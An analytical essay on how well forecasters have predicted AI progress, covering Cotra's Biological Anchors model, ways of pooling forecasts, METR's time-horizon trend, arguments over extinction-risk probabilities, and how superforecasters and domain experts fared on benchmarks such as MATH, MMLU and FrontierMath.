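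### Biological Anchors

Experts who work this way can still be badly wrong. The best-known example is *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), usually called Biological Anchors, by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated when transformative AI would arrive. Scott Alexander's summary, also titled *Biological Anchors*, describes this as AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did.

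Cotra first estimated how much computation the human brain does, then how much compute it would take to train a neural network of similar power with 2020 methods. Because nobody knew the right comparison, she used several. Some assumed that the AI would learn from tasks lasting seconds, others from tasks lasting much longer, and the most extreme counted all the computation in animals' nervous systems over the course of evolution. She took a weighted average of these "anchors", lowered the requirement each year to account for algorithmic progress, and estimated when someone could afford that much compute.

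One admiring reader compared Cotra's model to those that climate scientists use, and compared the alternatives to extrapolating from past temperatures or polling people with vaguely related credentials. People who disagreed with Cotra could put their own numbers into the model and see the result.

Cotra's numbers gave a median date of around 2050 for transformative AI. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander says that a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible. Nobody can score the date yet, but researchers can now check the inputs. Cotra was right that compute would drive progress and that progress would be fairly smooth, and she came close on how fast spending would rise and chips would get cheaper. But she expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, when they actually improved by about 200% a year. Effective compute therefore grew by a factor of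 10.7 a year instead of the 3.6 she predicted.

A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. Alexander puts the distance the model had to cover at about twelve orders of magnitude, a factor of a trillion. Growing 3.6 times a year, effective compute would take about 22 years to cover it, and growing 10.7 times a year, about 12. Correcting algorithmic progress alone would bring the 22 years down to about 13. (Cotra's full model gave later dates than this, as she didn't expect spending on compute to keep rising so quickly.)

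Cotra's efficiency estimate came mainly from a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. Cotra lowered this rate because she thought researchers can improve faster on a narrow, well-defined test than on something as broad as transformative AI. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones such as matching AlexNet. Using 68% in the simplified calculation would have given about 18 years, so her adjustment accounts for a little under half of the error from this input. The rest comes from the choice of evidence.

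Cotra had warned that she'd spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. The blogger Nostalgebraist identified the same weakness, and in 2022 a commenter on Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* pointed out that newer data suggested efficiency was doubling every year rather than every two and a half years. When an inside view is explicit, other specialists can find a faulty number and replace it, which is much harder to do with a superforecaster's 1% estimate.

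Alexander defends the method by arguing that correcting two inputs, compute growth and algorithmic progress, would have produced a forecast that still looked good six years later. As evidence, he cites Crox's update of a related model by Tom Davidson, which now gives a date of about 2030. But by Crox's account, the new growth rates alone moved Davidson's date for full automation of the economy only from 2040 to late 2034. To reach 2030, Crox also had to estimate the share of AI research tasks that 2024 systems could automate. He chose 2.5%, and said that such estimates were hard to ground in data.

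A respondent to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), a post by the AI risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, defends Cotra's approach differently, as a bad way of predicting timelines but better than all the others. The respondent says her dates were too late mainly because she left out how AI would speed up its own development. But Alexander thinks this effect has barely begun, so it can't explain why the inputs grew faster than she expected between 2020 and 2025.

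Yudkowsky had argued in 2021 that the brain comparisons meant nothing and that new methods would probably make the calculation obsolete. *Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* (2026) agrees. Multiplying rough guesses works if each is roughly right. When five guesses are each off by a factor of two, the errors partly cancel, and the product is typically off by a factor of a little under five. But one guess with no connection to reality ruins the result. The post's example is the evolution anchor, in which nematode worms do over 90% of the computing. Alexander argues that removing the extreme anchors barely changes the answer. The post compares this to an economist who includes both the return of Christ and the arrival of aliens in a growth forecast. Nobody would trust the rest of that forecast, even though the two might cancel out.

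The critics are right that the anchors were arbitrary, but the largest known error was in a more ordinary input, for which some data existed. Their stronger criticism is that Cotra's model left out test-time compute, the extra calculation a model does while answering a question. This calculation has let AI improve quickly with smaller increases in training compute. People still disagree about how much it matters in the long run, since answers that take a lot of calculation can cost more than hiring a person.

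The mistake may have spread because people relied on the model. Yudkowsky believes that Open Philanthropy's long timelines influenced which projects it funded. The respondent, who had worked at an organisation that Open Philanthropy funded, thinks the timelines made little difference to grants for technical research, because funders tend to plan for short timelines anyway. But the respondent agrees that some communities deferred heavily to Open Philanthropy's views.

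Cotra's forecasts were still much less sceptical than the superforecasters'. In August 2022, while the XPT was running, she put the chance of transformative AI by 2030 at about 15% and moved her median to about 2040. The superforecasters' median on the Bostrom question was 1%, though that question used a different definition. Cotra changed her forecast mainly because an AI might only need to automate most AI research to transform the world, since it could help build AI that does everything else.

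Newer inside views depend less on the brain. The AI Futures Project uses measurements of time horizons to estimate how much effective compute it would take to automate coding (*Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, 2026). Even with better measurements, such forecasts can still be wrong. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Cotra, who now works at METR, wrote that a time-horizon forecast she had based on past trends that January already looked much too low.

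## The case for pooling, trend lines or no deference at all

Instead of choosing between superforecasters and domain experts, a reader can average everyone's forecasts, or ignore them and extend a measured trend. Some critics go further and argue that nobody's probability estimates should guide policy on the most serious questions about AI.

### Pooling everyone

There are two standard ways to pool forecasts, and Eric Neyman's thesis *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) defines both. The linear pool is a weighted average of the probabilities. The logarithmic pool, for a yes-or-no question, is a weighted average of the log-odds, where the odds are p / (1 − p). With weights w₁, w₂ and so on that add up to 1:

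- Linear pool: p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …
- Logarithmic pool: ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁ ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) + w₂ ln(p₂ / (1 − p₂)) + …

On the Bostrom question, superforecasters said 1% and domain experts 9%. With equal weights, a linear pool gives 5%. A logarithmic pool instead averages the natural logarithms of the odds. The odds are 0.0101 and 0.0989, and their logarithms are −4.60 and −2.31. The average is −3.45, which converts back to odds of 0.0316, or a probability of about 3.1%. The choice of formula can settle a decision. For example, a $1 million precaution that would save $20 million if AGI arrived by 2030 breaks even at 5%, but at 3.1% its expected saving is about $610,000, which is less than it costs.

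The two pools differ most when someone gives an extreme answer. If the superforecasters had said 0.01% instead of 1%, the linear pool would have fallen from 5% to 4.5%, while the logarithmic pool would have fallen to 0.3%. The logarithmic pool's sensitivity is an advantage if very low forecasts reflect real knowledge. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, interpret the logarithmic pool as averaging the experts' evidence, so someone with strong evidence against an event has a large effect on the result.

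*Average probabilities, not log odds* recommends the linear pool when one forecaster has the right probability but you can't tell which one. A reader who can't judge either group is in roughly that position. If the superforecasters' 1% and the domain experts' 9% are equally likely to be the well-founded number, your probability should be 5%. The linear pool also limits the damage from a careless forecaster who says one in a trillion. But a commenter on the post pointed out that it handles careless high answers badly. If nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and a tenth says 1 in 10, the linear pool is about 1%, which would make the ticket seem well worth buying.

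Past results mostly favour the logarithmic pool. On 847 resolved Metaculus questions, it had a Brier score of 0.130, compared with 0.134 for the median and 0.138 for the linear pool. Giving more weight to recent forecasts improved scores more than the choice of formula did, and brought even the linear pool down to 0.122. *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts* recommends the logarithmic pool as the default, with exceptions.

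Neither pool is right when forecasters hold separate evidence. Suppose two experts both start at 50% on an event, and each independently finds evidence that lowers their estimate to 25%. Each has found 3-to-1 evidence against the event. Together that makes 9 to 1, so the combined forecast should be 10%, but both pools give 25%. Satopää (2015) argues that a weighted average therefore needs "extremizing", or pushing further from the starting point, much as the Good Judgment Project's algorithm pushed its forecasts towards 0% or 100%. Extremizing is less justified for the 1% and the 9%, because the XPT participants spent months exchanging arguments and had much of their evidence in common.

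With either formula, pooling cancels only unrelated errors. If 100 forecasters all expect slow progress, their forecasts of a benchmark score might all be 20 points too low. If each forecaster also has an unrelated error of about 10 points, a typical forecast misses by about 22 points, and the average of all 100 still misses by about 20.

Pooling the two groups' forecasts helps if one group is too low and the other too high. If both are too low, the pooled forecast is too, since any weighted average of 1% and 9% lies between them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the XPT's median forecasts were much more accurate than individual ones, though both groups underestimated AI progress. Pooling also requires deciding whom to trust. Weighting the two groups equally gives five domain experts as much influence as all the superforecasters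 together, while weighting individuals equally would give the five almost none.

### Following the trend line

Extending a trend seems to avoid the question of whom to trust, because two strangers who apply the same rule to the same data get the same forecast. The best-known trend for AI is METR's. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the measurement, which leads to a forecast in four steps:

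1. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software tasks and records how long the successful attempts take. For some tasks, it has to rely on estimates.
2. It runs an AI model six times on each task and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time.
3. The point where the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon.
4. It plots the horizons of successive leading models against their release dates and fits an exponential trend, which anyone can then extend.

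If the horizon doubles every d days, after t days it has grown by a factor of 2^(t/d). The doubling time depends on which years the line is fitted to. METR (2026) found 196 days using models since 2019, 131 days since 2023, and 89 days since 2024. The table extends each trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model released in February 2025 with a horizon of one hour. A working month is 167 hours.

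| Models used | Doubling time | Horizon in November 2026 | Horizon reaches one working month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 10 hours | Early 2029 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 30 hours | Late 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 150 hours | December 2026 |

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours that November, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The middle line came closest, although the comparison is rough because METR had introduced harder tasks. But the method gave a reader in January 2026 no reason to start the line in 2023, so the forecast still depended on the forecaster's judgement about which data to use.

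The growth rate is at least more certain than the time horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by at most 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. At 131 days per doubling, a shift that large would move the forecast date by only about five months, whereas the choice of years in the table moves it by more than two years.

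It is also unclear whether each doubling of the time horizon is equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This may explain part of the early growth.

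A trend line stops being useful once models solve nearly all of the benchmark. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that scores then can't rise further, and results on a harder replacement aren't comparable. Time horizons were meant to solve this by putting easy and hard tasks on one scale, but models reached the top of that scale too. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval as wide as 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks. By May 2026, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

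Trends also change. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic in 2026, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on a combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). A line fitted to the earlier scores would have missed about half of the year's progress. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt also underestimated the speedup, having expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

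Deciding whether a faster trend will last requires an inside view. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizeable share of compute spending. The 3.6-month estimate shows no slowdown yet. A reader who can't assess the argument about reinforcement learning still has to decide whom to believe.

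Finally, many important outcomes, such as human extinction or Bostrom affirming AGI, have no data series to extrapolate. Even performance on ordinary work is hard to predict from a trend line. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 its agents succeeded at 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, far short of a 27-hour horizon. Trend lines are still a strong default for predicting next year's value of something already measured, and individual XPT forecasters failed to beat simple extrapolation.

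### Deferring to nobody on catastrophe

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not base policy on anyone's estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI. In the XPT, the median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor think neither number has a usable basis. They consider the ways a forecaster could justify such a number to a sceptic and conclude that each fails.

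A forecaster could estimate a risk from a reference class of similar cases, as insurers estimate a driver's risk from accidents among similar drivers. Changing the comparison group might change the insurer's estimate by 20%. For extinction from AI, people have proposed reference classes such as animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

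Forecasters who lack past cases could use a tested theory instead. Nobody has seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but physicists can estimate the risk from the frequency of small impacts and the energy of large ones. No comparable theory covers technological progress or how people govern AI, and the future of AI depends on both. Narayanan and Kapoor consider estimates based on the brain's computing power much shakier than asteroid models, and note that those estimates don't address loss of control.

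That leaves the forecaster's record, which is the main argument for superforecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that skill at elections may not transfer, and that ordinary scoring can't detect exaggerated small risks. They consider two forecasters who know the true chance of every event, except that one never goes below 1%. They calculate that the better forecaster would need around a trillion forecasts to have a 95% chance of being ahead on the Brier score, or 100 million on a logarithmic score. This assumes that the two forecast different events. If they answered the same questions, luck would affect both almost equally, and about 80,000 questions would be enough with the Brier score. The IARPA tournament had only hundreds, so the objection about scoring still holds in practice.

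Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a good record of forecasting AI milestones is evidence of skill at forecasting future ones. They also say they would use the superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk if they had to use one. They advise choosing policies that help across a range of possible risk levels, including a negligible one, and rejecting restrictions on AI development.

Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replied that probabilities for rare and unprecedented events can be useful for policy. Hickman argues that they make forecasters accountable, by showing who is consistently right about AI progress, and that they complement methods such as scenario planning. This argument is convincing for milestones, but for extinction it assumes that forecasters who are accurate about milestones will also be accurate about extinction, which Narayanan and Kapoor deny.

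Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) accused them of misunderstanding Bayesian probability, in which a probability expresses a degree of belief and doesn't require a series of past cases. But they accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events. They argue that these particular numbers are too poorly supported to justify limiting people's freedom.

A reader of the essay raised a more damaging objection, asking how Narayanan and Kapoor could be confident that restrictions were unnecessary and likely to increase the risk if nobody can estimate that risk. A government that weighs expected costs and declines the $1 million precaution is also acting as if the chance of AGI by 2030 were below 5%, even if it refuses to name a probability. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict others. That is a principle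 about legitimate government, and someone could accept it while believing the risk is high.

### What deference does to a group

Larsen objects to deference even when the people deferred to are reliable. If everyone keeps adjusting their views to match everyone else's, Larsen argues, a community produces fewer new ideas and becomes prone to cascades, in which people adopt a view because others seem to hold it. Beliefs also get vaguer as they spread, since people who hear a conclusion second-hand rarely get all the reasoning. Larsen thinks people should state their own inside views, even if those are somewhat less accurate, because listeners learn more from them.

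A small example shows how hearing other people's forecasts can distort a pooled average. Anna, Ben and Carla have private estimates of 30%, 10% and 10%, which average about 17%. Anna speaks first. Ben moves halfway towards her and says 20%. Carla moves halfway towards the average of what she has heard and says 17.5%. To an outsider, the three would seem to roughly agree. Their public forecasts average 22.5%, and Anna's private estimate accounts for 62.5% of the weight in that average.

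Something similar may have happened after METR published its findings about Anthropic in November 2026. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that prominent figures in AI safety, a small and closely connected field, became sharply more alarmed within weeks, and that METR's report was the most influential new evidence. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, notes that METR admits readers have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Forecasters can reasonably update on the report, but their resulting forecasts are not independent.

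Birnbaum agrees that cascades are harmful but doubts that inside views protect anyone from groupthink, because the people around us influence which counterarguments we look for. Birnbaum would rather people say which of their views are inside views and which take account of what others think. As a compromise, Birnbaum suggests arguing from the inside view but giving the outside view some weight when acting. For example, a researcher whose own analysis gives 30%, while outside forecasters give 4%, would defend the 30% in debate but might plan around the average, 17%. Colleagues would then hear the researcher's own argument, and the researcher's decisions wouldn't depend entirely on that argument being right.

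Birnbaum doesn't say how much weight the outside view should get, and admits to being unsure what the right policy is. Also, the compromise is meant for people who have an inside view. A reader without one still has to rely on other people's estimates, and can pool them sensibly only by finding out who reached theirs independently.

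## What forecasters of 2021 and 2022 got wrong about AI benchmarks

Most arguments about who forecasts AI well draw on two sets of predictions. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned one in 2021 from contestants on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute collected the other in 2022 as part of the XPT. In both, forecasters predicted how high AI systems would score on particular benchmarks by particular dates, and most of the scores were well above what they expected.

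### The Hypermind contest

The contest's most discussed benchmark, MATH, has 12,500 problems from high-school mathematics competitions, in seven subjects and at five levels of difficulty. The answers are open-ended, so guessing almost never works. When Steinhardt's group released MATH in 2021, it looked far too hard for any existing system. Clark (2021), in *Import AI 240*, listed four earlier benchmarks that new models had overcome, and presented MATH as an exception on which making models larger did not help. The other relevant benchmark, MMLU, is a collection of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level, on which experts would score about 90%.

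When the contest opened in August 2021, the best systems scored 6.9% on MATH and 44% on MMLU. Contestants gave a probability distribution for the best score any system would reach by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each benchmark had $5,000 in prize money, with larger payouts for the later dates. Under the rules in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*, a score counted if a published paper or an AI company's official announcement reported it, even if the model was unreleased.

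Steinhardt (2022), in *AI Forecasting One Year In*, compared the contest's forecasts with the first year's results. The forecasters expected the best system to score 12.7% on MATH, but it scored 50.3%, almost the 52% they had expected for 2025. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the best system scored 68%. Both results were far out in the tails of their probability distributions. The forecasters did better on the contest's other two benchmarks. AI improved somewhat faster than they expected at recognising what happens in videos, and somewhat more slowly at classifying images altered to fool it.

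Part of the error on MATH was due to timing. The 50.3% score came from Minerva, a model Google published on 30 June 2022, the day the question closed. The record until then was about 7%, so if the deadline had been one day earlier, the contestants would have looked slightly too optimistic. A single date is a noisy test of a forecaster when scores jump like this. But the contestants forecast only 21% for the following June, and Steinhardt reported in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) that the best score by then was 69.6%.

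The contest may not have been a failure by superforecasters, though people often cite it as one. Steinhardt called the contestants professional forecasters in his 2022 post. He called them superforecasters in his 2023 post, but defined the word in a footnote as any generalist forecaster with a strong record. He didn't say in either post that they had qualified through the Good Judgment Project. He also applied the word to Eli Lifland of Samotsvety, who had published his own contest forecasts, and Lifland replied that he wasn't a superforecaster in the trademarked sense. One participant in both the contest and the XPT thought that Hypermind's forecasters were less informed.

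Hypermind's software also limited how widely contestants could spread their probabilities, which can make a moderate error look absurd. Suppose a contestant's distribution for MMLU was bell-shaped and centred on 57%. A score of 68% or more would have a probability of about 0.3% if the standard deviation were 4 points, and about 8% if it were 8 points. Lifland had asked in his notes at the time why the limit was so low. Looking back, he thought there was a 40% chance that the MMLU result would have fallen inside his 90% interval without the limit, but he was 90% sure that the MATH result would still have been above his 95th percentile. The limit also can't explain why the central forecasts were too low.

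Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety about $2,500 for a separate forecast of MATH, and neither caveat applies to that one. He chose the team for its good record and its interest in AI, and the software it used allowed any distribution. The 50.3% that Minerva reached in 2022 was at about the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for the best score in 2026. Strong forecasters who followed AI closely therefore gave only about a 25% chance that the best score in 2026 would be higher than that. This is better evidence than the contest that progress on MATH surprised skilled generalists.

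The contest had no separate group of experts. The 2026 review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites it as showing that AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress, with the results in the far right tail of their distributions. But Steinhardt was describing only the Hypermind contestants' distributions there. His evidence about experts came from conversations. He guessed in 2022 that the median machine learning researcher would have done even worse than the contestants. In 2021 he had been surprised that the contestants expected more than 50% on MATH by 2025, and he thought he was more optimistic about progress than most of his colleagues. At least one person had told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far out of reach.

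A better reference class might have helped. One reader of the 2022 post suggested looking at how quickly scores had risen on earlier benchmarks after their release, and gave the example of LAMBADA, a language test on which the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. The best score on MATH rose by almost exactly the same amount in little more than a year. The reader admitted to having the benefit of hindsight, and one example doesn't establish a base rate, but Clark's list of beaten benchmarks was public before the contest began. A forecast based on new benchmarks in general would have allowed for a jump, unlike one based on MATH's own short history.

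### Forecasts made after the surprise

In July 2022, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. For MATH, he listed possible ways to improve on Minerva, such as better prompting, more mathematical training text and a larger model, and estimated how many percentage points each might add. He could easily imagine a total gain of 14 points, and he centred his final distribution on a larger gain. The actual score of 69.6% was at his 41st percentile, so he had been slightly too optimistic. On MMLU, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 86.4%, at his 66th percentile.

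His reasoning was less accurate than his numerical forecasts. He later guessed that 8 of the roughly 18 points gained on MATH came from training the model on its own correct step-by-step solutions. He had expected step-by-step reasoning to improve, but mostly through changes in how people prompt a finished model. He had also forgotten that companies would train new models on more data as well as make them larger.

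The Hypermind contestants could revise their forecasts for June 2023 until 14 August 2022, about a month after Steinhardt published his. He had pointed out that their median for MMLU, 72.5%, seemed too low, because combining the strengths of two existing systems would already give about 74.2%. The result was still far outside their range. Specialists can notice problems like the one Steinhardt raised, which a generalist with a good sense of base rates may miss. On MATH, however, the contestants did better than Steinhardt, because the result fell within their range, which was narrower than his.

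The Metaculus crowd did slightly better than Steinhardt overall. Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, so the year's best result came from neither a panel of experts nor superforecasters in the strict sense. However, the comparison covered only two questions, and Steinhardt judged it while competing in it.

### The XPT's questions about AI

The XPT ran from June to October 2022, so some of its forecasters already knew about the first year's surprise. One mentioned the Hypermind contest in a written explanation and took it "as a warning to not underestimate future progress".

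Accounts of the XPT differ on how many of its 169 participants were superforecasters and how many were experts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) rounds the total to 170 and splits it evenly. Hadshar gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but also says that 88 superforecasters answered the questions on AI catastrophe. The two totals must be swapped, which makes it 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. About 30 of the experts specialised in AI. The others worked on different threats, such as nuclear war, or on existential risk in general.

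The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone, then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third stage, the organisers merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, and the members debated and forecast again. In the fourth, everyone could revise their forecasts one last time. For questions about 2024 and 2030, the institute promised prizes for accuracy, to be awarded once the answers were known. Questions about later dates used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what the other participants will say. There were also prizes for explanations that helped others forecast better.

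One participant in the tournament recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single opening forecast and gradually losing motivation. Another found it tedious at times but kept going. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) gives dropout rates of 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts. The experts who finished were therefore unusually willing, and may not represent their fields.

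By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. Four of them concerned AI benchmarks or competitions, and the Forecasting Research Institute has published the probability that each group gave to what happened:

| What happened | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
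| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

QuALITY tests whether a model can answer questions about long passages of text. For the three benchmarks, participants forecast a range of possible scores, so the percentages most naturally mean the chance of a score at least as high as the actual one. The MATH and MMLU forecasts were for 2024. Participants also forecast the year an AI system would first win gold at the Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school pupils.

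The experts did better on all four, but their forecasts were still off. Giving an 8.6% chance to something that happens is a much worse error than giving it 43.5%. If we treat the Olympiad as a yes-or-no question about July 2025, the experts' Brier score was 0.84 and the superforecasters' was 0.95, both far worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would have scored.

The institute's summary of these results doesn't list how many experts answered each question. About 30 AI experts answered the questions on AI catastrophe, but only five domain experts answered the one about Bostrom, so the numbers could be small. This matters most for low probabilities. If ten experts answered the Olympiad question and the 8.6% is their mean, nine of them could have said 4% and one 50%. With about 88 superforecasters, no single person could move the group's figure that far.

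The Olympiad result was also close. Google and OpenAI both announced models that had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that those five happened to be no harder than problems AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved. If one more problem had been very hard, the models would probably have missed gold, and both groups' low forecasts would have looked reasonable for at least another year.

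On MATH, the experts' early forecasts were much higher than the superforecasters'. Steinhardt suspected that the experts already knew about Minerva's result, which came out shortly before most participants submitted their first forecasts, and this would explain some of the gap. The superforecasters' 95th percentile for 2024 was at first 55%, barely above Minerva's score. Knowing the latest results is a real advantage of expertise, but a superforecaster can catch up by reading one paper, and the superforecasters did raise their forecasts a great deal by the final stage. They were more responsive here than on catastrophic risks. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months of discussion, neither side had materially changed the other's views on those risks.

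The superforecasters' final forecasts were still too low. In August 2023, Steinhardt checked them against the Metaculus crowd's newer forecast for 2024. Metaculus gave a 25% chance that the MATH score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 50% chance for MMLU. If the superforecasters had been well calibrated, both numbers should have been near 5%. The experts had a better idea of where scores were heading but were also too confident. Metaculus gave a 15% chance that the MATH score would exceed their 95th percentile, and a 30% chance for MMLU. Their median for MATH was about 80%, almost the same as Steinhardt's, but their 95th percentile was 95%, while his was 97.5%.

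In 2022, Steinhardt thought experts were worse than generalists at predicting benchmarks, but he changed his mind a year later because the XPT's experts looked better. He suggested two reasons for the difference. Experts who bother to register a forecast may be more accurate than those who don't, and people think harder about a number they have to write down, with money at stake, than about a casual remark. If he is right, an expert's forecast in a tournament deserves more trust than the same expert's opinion in an interview.

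### Accuracy on all the resolved questions

Although the experts had an advantage on AI, the Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and domain experts performed about equally well across all 38 resolved questions, which also covered nuclear weapons, bioweapons and climate technology. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. If accuracy follows a bell curve, that is the gap between the 50th and 57th percentiles. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

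The experts could have had a clear lead on AI and still tied overall, because the four outcomes in the table are a small part of the total. If they had been half a standard deviation more accurate on those four and equal on the other 34, their average lead would have been about 0.05 standard deviations, far too small to detect. The tie does count against a general rule that specialists beat superforecasters in their own fields, since the comparison used experts' forecasts on questions within their specialism. For example, experts were further from the truth than superforecasters on the cost of green hydrogen.

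Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the largest gap between groups. On a bell curve, that would move a typical participant to about the 84th percentile. For a mixed set of short-term questions, using the median of many forecasts therefore matters more than who made them. A median could help less on the AI questions, because so many participants were wrong in the same direction.

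Individual participants also failed to beat two rules that need no expertise, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median forecasts may have done slightly better than predicting no change, though the evidence is weak, and they did not beat extending the trend. The institute attributes this to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. As in Sempere's example of rare catastrophes, a forecast of 0% looks good as long as the event has not happened.

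Predicting no change would have been a poor rule for AI benchmarks. In the first year of the Hypermind contest, that prediction would have been off by 43 points on MATH and 24 on MMLU. The contestants' forecasts were off by 38 and 11.

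## How forecasts made in 2025 and 2026 have turned out

By 2025, forecasters could see that earlier predictions had badly underestimated progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. The gap between superforecasters and domain experts mostly narrowed, as would be expected if superforecasters had learned from this. On some questions, superforecasters now expect faster progress than experts do. But both groups' forecasts were still too low on most of the questions that have since been settled.

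### The LEAP panel

Most of the evidence comes from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which has surveyed the same people every month since June 2025. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) count 339 experts in the first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. They weight the four professions equally, so economists and policy specialists together make up half of what LEAP calls the expert view.

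The superforecasters come from Good Judgment Inc's list, which most of them joined through the IARPA tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public for one typical survey.

Each question comes with background, past values and exact rules for deciding the answer. Participants usually give three numbers: a median, a low figure that they think the true value has a 25% chance of falling below, and a high figure that they think it has a 25% chance of exceeding. More accurate forecasts earn more money. The median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each survey and the median expert spent 44, so superforecasters' numbers weren't low because they rushed.

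The experts who answered were not quite typical of those invited. Effective altruists made up 14% of those invited but 28% of those who answered, while employees of top AI labs made up 18% of those invited but 8% of those who answered. Murphy and colleagues weighted the responses to correct for this, which hardly changed the results. Weighting can't correct for any difference in views between the lab employees who answered and those who didn't.

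*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that LEAP asked experts what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030 to describe AI progress. The average answer of 23% therefore shouldn't be read as the chance that experts gave to rapid progress by 2030. Someone who is sure that progress will be moderate, but expects a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, would answer 25%. The LEAP team has since corrected its wording. The survey's questions about benchmarks don't have this problem.

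### FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro

In the first survey, in summer 2025, participants forecast the best score on FrontierMath at the end of 2025, 2027 and 2030. The record they saw was 19%. The median expert predicted 31%, 55% and 75%, and the median member of the public predicted 27%, 38% and 50%. Superforecasters gave answers similar to the experts'.

The best score at the end of 2025 was about 41%, so the experts' forecasts from a few months earlier were 10 points too low, a moderate error. Their longer-range forecasts were much worse. The median expert gave only a 25% chance that the score would be above 93% at the end of 2030, but it had reached 94% by September 2026.

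Todd, who scored many of these forecasts in October 2026, concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most. That conclusion doesn't fit the FrontierMath forecasts, where superforecasters were about level with experts and only the public was clearly lower.

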